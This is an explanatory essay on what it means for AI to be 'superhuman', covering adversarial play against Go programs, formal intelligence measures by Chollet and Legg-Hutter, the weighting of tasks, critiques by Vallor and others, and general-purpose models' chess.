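People have written engines for many chess variants, including Fairy-Stockfish, which is adapted from Stockfish. The human advantage therefore lasts only until someone adapts the software. Deep search might be enough to beat a grandmaster at a variant close to ordinary chess even before the evaluation is fully adjusted. In a fair comparison, the organizers would announce the new rules to both sides at the same time and state whether programmers may help the engine. If they may, the grandmaster is playing against a team of people with an engine.

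### Is an exploitable system superhuman?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that a program isn't superhuman if strong human players can beat it. One objection is that a computer found the winning strategy. The author replies in the comments that a chess player who beat Carlsen using ideas found with an engine or a friend would still have beaten him.

A commenter answered that the preparation against KataGo was on a different scale. If someone trained a program to exploit Carlsen by consulting a perfect simulation of him millions of times, it would be doubtful whether they had beaten him by their own skill. Champions presumably have blind spots too, but nobody can search for them in this way. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before the attack.

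This is a good objection to treating the adversary's 97% as proof that KataGo is worse than a champion, but it defends KataGo's later results less convincingly. Pelrine used the same basic plan repeatedly, while a professional who had lost a ring once would watch for that plan in the next game. Even after training on many examples, KataGo lost to variations that amateurs handle easily.

In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024), Gleave, who led both studies, now calls such programs "typically superhuman", and Wu calls them "superhuman on average" but not in the worst cases. Both descriptions fit the evidence. A claim that a program is superior to every opponent should include a date, because an opponent's chances depend on which weaknesses are publicly known.

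A commenter on *At what point is Ai judged to have “superhuman performance”* suggests reporting both the rank of the best person the system beats more than 40% of the time and the rank of the weakest person who beats it more than 60% of the time. For most human players, the two ranks would be close together. For KataGo in 2022, the first would have been the rank of the best player in the world, and the second would have been no higher than Pelrine's amateur rank. The second rank can only fall as more people try the attack, so a system that nobody has attacked will look better than it should.

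To compare a program with a champion fairly, testers would have to give attackers the same opportunities against both. They could allow each attacking team the same number of practice games, perhaps a few hundred, along with all the target's published games and the same computing power. Between games, the champion could study any losses, and the program's developers could study its losses and retrain it. Testers would then count how often each team won. An attack that needs millions of practice games could not be part of this comparison, but testers should report it separately, because a real opponent of the program could use it.

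Showing that a system is superior in every position requires another test. Tseng and colleagues call a system "human-robust" if at no point could a person of ordinary skill take over a decision and consistently get a substantially better result. Someone who knows how the game went chooses the moment, but the person taking over doesn't know what happened next. None of the Go programs in their study passed, because amateurs could avoid the decisive mistakes almost every time.

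Human champions would fail this test too. In 2006, Kramnik overlooked Deep Fritz's threat of checkmate in one move, which almost any club player would have prevented. If one such mistake is enough to fail, no champion is superior to ordinary players in every position, and the standard is too strict to separate people from machines. A more useful measure is how often an opponent can cause the mistake. Nobody could have made Kramnik miss that checkmate in game after game, whereas the adversary got KataGo to lose its ring in almost every game.

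## What superhuman skill shows about intelligence

Even a chess engine so robust that no champion could trouble it in any position would be unable to do unrelated tasks, such as booking a train ticket. How much its skill shows about its intelligence is therefore a separate question from how robust that skill is. For decades, many researchers expected skill at chess to show a great deal about intelligence.

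### Why chess looked like a test of thought

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, argued in *Programming a computer for playing chess* (1950) that chess was a good problem for a machine because its rules and goal are exact, it is neither trivial nor too difficult, and people generally believe that playing it well requires thinking. He wrote that a successful program would force us either to admit that machines might think or to "further restrict our concept" of thinking.

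In 1973 the psychologist Allen Newell summarized research on human players, which had found that chess involves "forms of reasoning and search and complex perceptual and memorial processes", along with planning and several kinds of learning. Chollet (2019) quotes this passage in *On the Measure of Intelligence* and points out the assumption behind it, that a machine would need the same general abilities to play well. A person with those abilities can apply them to chess, but Deep Blue showed that a program can play well without them by taking shortcuts that have little to do with human thought, such as searching an enormous number of positions.

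Chess skill is better evidence of general ability in a person than in an engine, because people learn the game with abilities that also let them learn languages, trades and other games. An engine may owe its skill to the people who programmed it. Chollet compares such a program to the ink and paper of a written proof, since the intelligence was in the author. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter argue similarly in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be formidable, but Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it.

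### How closely chess skill follows intelligence in people

Among chess players, skill at the game is only modest evidence of high intelligence. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants. Across four broad abilities (reasoning about new problems, acquired knowledge, short-term memory and mental speed), the average correlation with chess skill was r = 0.24, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one.

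The square of r, here about 6%, is the share of the variation in cognitive ability that is associated with variation in chess skill. If a player is two standard deviations better at chess than the average participant, the best guess is that their cognitive ability is 0.48 standard deviations above the average, or about 7 IQ points.

| Ability and group | Correlation with chess skill |
|---|---|
| Reasoning, players with a chess ranking | 0.14 |
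| Reasoning, players without a ranking | 0.32 |
| Reasoning, adults | 0.11 |
| Reasoning, young players | 0.32 |
| Ability with numbers, all players | 0.35 |
| Verbal ability, all players | 0.19 |
| Visual and spatial ability, all players | 0.13 |

The lower correlations for ranked players and adults could mean that experience gradually replaces general reasoning. But all the adults had rankings and most of the young players did not, so the studies can't separate age from skill. The ranked players were also unusually similar in strength, which makes any correlation look smaller. Their ratings had a standard deviation of 148 points, compared with the 200 for which Elo designed his scale. The usual correction would raise their correlation only from 0.14 to about 0.19.

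The figures also exclude people who never took up the game. According to *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than non-players in overall cognitive ability. Burgoyne draws a comparison with top basketball players, who are nearly all tall, so their height is almost no help in predicting how many points they score (Medical Xpress, 2016).

These weak correlations are compatible with Chollet's view that we can safely infer intelligence from a person's chess. He means a general ability to learn, which practically every player has, while the correlations concern differences in that ability between players. Whether an engine has the ability at all is in doubt.

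### Skill bought with data and built-in knowledge

This doubt can also apply to programs that learn from data. Chollet argues that developers can reach almost any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge or supplying more training examples. He imagines a program that stores a good action for each of a vast number of situations in a video game. In a new situation, it takes the action stored for the most similar one. With enough examples it could master any such game, but it would be no better at handling situations unlike those it had stored.

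OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 system, shows how much practice can go into an AI system's skill. It trained on 45,000 years of play. A professional who plays eight hours a day for ten years accumulates a little over three years, so the system had about 13,500 times as much. Even so, Chollet notes that players well below champion level found ways to beat it reliably within days.

He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill over a range of tasks, given what the system started with and how much practice it had. If two systems begin with similar knowledge and practise equally on unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one ends up better at them. His formal definition distinguishes between the learning system and the "skill program" it produces for a particular task. For AlphaZero, the learning system would be the training method and the skill program would be the finished network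 that plays chess.

The formal version also needs a measure of how far a task goes beyond its training examples. Chollet calls this generalisation difficulty:

difficulty = H(solution | training solution) / H(solution)

H(solution) is the length of the shortest program that does well enough in the final test. The numerator is the length of the shortest program that could produce that solution from the simplest solution that was perfect in training. If the full solution takes 1,000 bits and the program that converts the training solution into it takes 400, the difficulty is 0.4. If the training solution already works in the test, the difficulty is practically zero and the system has not had to generalise.

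Leaving out some details, each task adds to a system's intelligence in proportion to

value × difficulty / (built-in knowledge + experience)

Under Chollet's measure of intelligence, if two systems find a task equally difficult and one reaches the required skill with a hundredth of the other's knowledge and experience, it gets a hundred times the credit. Someone still has to choose how much each task counts, and Chollet accepts that this choice is subjective. To compare machines with people, he would count only tasks that matter to people.

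Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning has had a mixed reception. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether it is all that people mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests built on the definition may measure aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle, while definitions based on performance may instead be so loose that existing systems meet them trivially. People also sometimes want knowledge rather than speed of learning. A doctor who studied for twice as long as her colleagues but now makes better diagnoses would score lower on Chollet's measure, although most patients would prefer her.

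### A measure without humans in it

Legg and Hutter instead base intelligence on performance across every possible task. They define it informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, two coins are tossed, and the player wins both by correctly guessing the number of heads. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player notices and changes the guess. A chess game, an exam or a job can also be described as an environment.

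The measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is limited. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, and each additional bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.

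The environments have to be weighted unequally because there are infinitely many of them, and giving each the same positive weight would make the sum infinite. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments for the same reason that people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A complicated formula also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but intelligence tests treat 10 as correct.

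The formula does not refer to humans. An agent would be superhuman if its total exceeded every person's, whether or not it was good at the things people value. Nobody can calculate the totals, because no program can compute K for every environment. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) says that turning the measure into a test requires finding a replacement for K, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the original measure a purely theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

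The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in, a problem that better approximations would not remove. If a program for the rules of chess and a strong opponent takes 5,000 bits, chess has a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, and superhuman skill at it adds almost nothing to the total score. In a language with a one-bit command for that chess environment, its weight would be one half, at least as much as all other environments combined. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that almost all environments need more than 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on those that need fewer.

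*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the choice of language can matter. For any strategy that a computer can carry out, there is a language that brings its score arbitrarily close to the highest possible. Such a language gives great weight to an environment that permanently ends all rewards as soon as the agent departs from that strategy. In another language, AIXI, a theoretical agent designed to have the highest score, can come arbitrarily close to the lowest. The paper concludes that the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective". Most people would find such languages contrived, but there is no agreed way to exclude them.

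### Combining tasks into one verdict

Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some, so we can't avoid weights by requiring a machine to be better at everything. Whenever two agents behave differently, some environment rewards what the first does and punishes what the second does. Similarly, under the No Free Lunch theorem, which Chollet cites, any two methods of searching for solutions do equally well when averaged equally over every possible problem. A claim that a machine is better than people overall therefore has to start from a shorter list of tasks.

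Suppose the list has three tasks, each with a score from 0 to 100.

| Task | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 40 | 95 |
| Medical diagnosis | 60 | 80 |
| Household repairs | 90 | 20 |

With the scores in the table, whether the machine or the person has the higher average depends on how the tasks are weighted. Equal weights give the machine an average of 65 and the person 63.3. If repairs count for half and the other tasks for a quarter each, the person leads by 70 to 53.8. With chess and diagnosis weighted equally, the person leads once repairs count for more than about 35% of the total. If the machine scored 95 at repairs, it would be better at all three tasks and would lead under any weights.

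The result of weighting tasks equally depends on how somebody divides them up, so equal weights are not neutral. Splitting household repairs into plumbing, wiring and carpentry, each with the original scores, puts the person ahead by 74 to 47. Splitting chess into blitz, rapid and slow chess instead puts the machine ahead by 77 to 54, although neither the person's abilities nor the machine's have changed.

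Whether "superhuman overall" is defined depends on how lopsided the scores are across domains. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A machine that meets this definition leads almost everywhere, so the weight given to each domain rarely matters. Suppose a machine leads a person by 20 points in 97 domains and trails by 50 in three. The person scores higher overall only if those three domains carry more than about 29% of the weight, nearly ten times their equal share. People could still argue about what counts as a domain and which domains are of interest, but most reasonable answers would give the same verdict.

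The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's definition is much looser. According to Vallor's *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, his website describes superhuman AI as a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". This sets no standard for the remaining tasks, so the machine in the table could qualify however bad it was at repairs. A pocket calculator could qualify too if each multiplication counts as a separate task. Bengio uses the term to warn that people may lose control of AI. For that purpose, a list of the relevant abilities, such as persuasion or breaking into computers, would be more informative than a count of tasks.

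OpenAI's charter comes closest to supplying weights. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that under an October 2025 agreement with Microsoft, an expert panel must verify any announcement by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. But market prices are awkward weights, because they fall once machines can do the work cheaply. If diagnosis became almost free, it would make up a smaller share of economic value and household repairs a larger one. A machine that mastered diagnosis could therefore end up further from meeting the definition, unless the panel used prices from a fixed year.

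### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any single scale of intelligence must be arbitrary. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are very many kinds of goals and environments, and there is no uniquely correct way to list or weight them. If one model of intelligence gives a system a score of 3.56, another equally plausible model will give it a very different score. Yudkowsky's scale, a line running from the mouse to Einstein and beyond, assumes the kind of ordering they reject.

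A single number describes human intelligence fairly well because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern as a general factor, called g. AI models may also have a general factor, but that alone would not put them on the same scale as people, because the two factors could weight different abilities. A person's high IQ score is a reason to expect other abilities that the test didn't cover, but a language model can get the same score without having them, just as a chess engine can play chess without being able to learn a card game.

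Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines strengths and weaknesses in ways we don't see in people. A system may show remarkable insight into a subject and then make an error in it that hardly any person would make. They argue that such an error doesn't prove the system has no intelligence, as critics sometimes claim, because humans fall for optical illusions that would look just as ridiculous to a mind immune to them. Chollet gives another human example. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point.

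The argument is convincing against exact scores and close rankings. It is weaker against lopsided comparisons, because Model X and Model Y may give two systems different scores and still rank the same one higher. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible standard. If so, a system could in principle be broader and more capable than people by almost any plausible standard. They consider this unlikely as long as machines and brains work differently, since people should then keep some advantages. That prediction about future systems could be wrong even if they are right about scales.

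### Whether intelligence consists of tasks

Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to the list of tasks itself. To her, "superhuman" means "human, but more so". Superman qualifies because he loves, grieves and doubts as people do, but has greater powers. We don't call aeroplanes superhuman, although they travel faster than any runner. She argues that calling an AI system superhuman because it completes tasks better than people implies that human intelligence is only the ability to complete tasks. In her view, this devalues things like playing with a child, which have no correct solution.

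She raised this with Bengio at a conference in September 2023. He asked if she didn't think her brain was a machine, and why a silicon machine couldn't perform the same computations. His reply is relevant to what machines could one day do, but it doesn't answer her question, because even if the brain is a computer, it may do much that no list of benchmark tasks includes.

Vallor's case depends partly on her claim that current AI systems have no consciousness or feeling, which she asserts without argument. Her objection also applies only to some uses of "superhuman". She distinguishes superhuman speed or accuracy from being superhuman, and calling Stockfish superhuman at chess describes only the quality of its play. Her objection is much stronger against phrases that name no task, such as "superhuman AI", because readers have to guess what the machine is supposed to do better.

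Testing more abilities could address part of her concern. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain that researchers usually call a problem solved once a system working alone passes the human baseline. This overlooks whether the system asks useful questions, admits uncertainty, adapts to what its partner wants and helps that person learn. They cite evidence that making a system more accurate on its own can make a human-machine team perform worse, because the person finds it harder to predict when the system will be wrong. These abilities are measurable, so testers could include them. Love and grief are not skills in the same sense, and a performance test can't show whether a machine has them.

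### Moving the standard

Defenders of AI often reply that critics change the definition of intelligence whenever a machine meets it, a pattern sometimes called the AI effect. The writer Pamela McCorduck described a chorus of critics saying "that's not thinking" after each success. Chess lost much of its status as a sign of thought after 1997. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 decisively passed the Turing test in 2025, with judges in text conversations unable to reliably tell it from a person, but the result barely made the news. The article suggests that today's systems would have astonished people in the 1990s, who might have called them superhuman.

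What people in the 1990s would have said is weak evidence, since earlier experts were wrong about what chess requires. Chollet responds to the AI effect by arguing that critics were right to drop chess, because skill is only the product of intelligence, and Deep Blue's skill was the product of its engineers' intelligence. Changing a standard is reasonable when somebody can explain how a system passed the test without the ability the test was meant to detect, which is easy to do for Deep Blue.

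In 2019, Chollet argued that his ARC puzzles could measure a human-like form of general intelligence. Models now solve most of the original set for less than a dollar per puzzle, and ARC Prize has moved on to new tests. That move is defensible, since the 2019 paper already discussed weaknesses in the puzzles and o3 had trained on many of the public ones. But if critics always treat passing a test as proof that the test was too easy, the tests can only provide evidence against machine intelligence. Critics could avoid this by saying in advance what result would change their minds.

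Defenders also point to breadth. Special preparation may explain one impressive skill, but it is harder for it to explain many unrelated ones. Suppose a system with little general ability has a 50% chance of passing any given test, because its developers prepared it or the test has a shortcut. If the results were independent, its chance of passing ten tests would be 1 in 1,024. A language model's results aren't independent, since training on a large share of what people have written may prepare it for all ten. Breadth is therefore better evidence of general ability when the tasks are new to the model and its developers.

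### General-purpose models and their chess

Current models give the argument from breadth far more support than Deep Blue did. General-purpose models beat champion debaters at changing minds in text conversations, and GPT-6 Astra practically reached the human reference on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Chollet wrote in 2019 that the only skill that demonstrates intelligence is learning across a broad range of tasks. Learning the rules and goals of games without instructions is at least a limited example of this. It counts against his view that the neural networks of that time could deal only with situations close to their training data, though he allowed that later methods might generalise better.

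Their chess has been much less impressive. In August 2025, Kaggle, a Google platform for machine-learning competitions, held a knockout tournament between eight general-purpose models, which had to play without a chess engine. One model lost all its games because it kept proposing illegal moves. OpenAI's o3 won the final 4–0 against xAI's Grok 4. Carlsen, who commented on the final, guessed that o3 played at a rating of about 1200 and Grok 4 at about 800. At 1200, o3 would be expected to score about 15 points in 100 games against an average player rated 1500. Newer models may play much better.

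o3, which plays chess like a casual amateur, scored about twice as high as expert virologists on a test of laboratory problems in their own specialities. It can also write a working computer program in seconds. No familiar kind of person has this combination of abilities, which is a good example of what Chilson and Schwitzgebel mean by strange intelligence. Together, Stockfish and o3 contradict the old view of chess, because Stockfish plays superbly without general ability, while o3 plays badly but is useful for a wide range of intellectual work. Most clever people also play chess badly, because they have never practised.

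A language model's moderate skill at chess could be better evidence of general ability than an engine's brilliant play, if the model worked out good moves from a general understanding of the rules. But models train on text that includes a great many chess games and books, so their skill may also come from extensive training on chess. An invented board game with unpublished rules would be a better test. The tester could explain it to a model and to human beginners, let both practise for the same number of games, and compare how quickly they improved. Giving the model a chess engine would test something else, since either a model or a person with an engine would immediately play better than any champion.

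### What a lead shows about the task

A machine's superhuman score is often better evidence about the task than about the machine. If a system beats the best people under fair conditions, they were not performing as well as possible. Before strong chess engines existed, nobody could be sure from champions' games alone how much better chess could be played, but we now know that it could be played a good deal better.

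If a machine beats people at a task, then people had not reached the limit of possible performance. But if no machine has beaten them, people may be close to the limit or the machines may just be bad at the task. We can tell which if the task is small enough to analyse completely, like tic-tac-toe.

What a superhuman result shows about intelligence also depends on which human limit the machine exceeded. The AI systems' lead over the coached debaters depended on writing more and faster, so the persuasion experiments show that people are limited by how much they can write in a few minutes. They don't show that there are better arguments than the ones the debaters would have made with more time.
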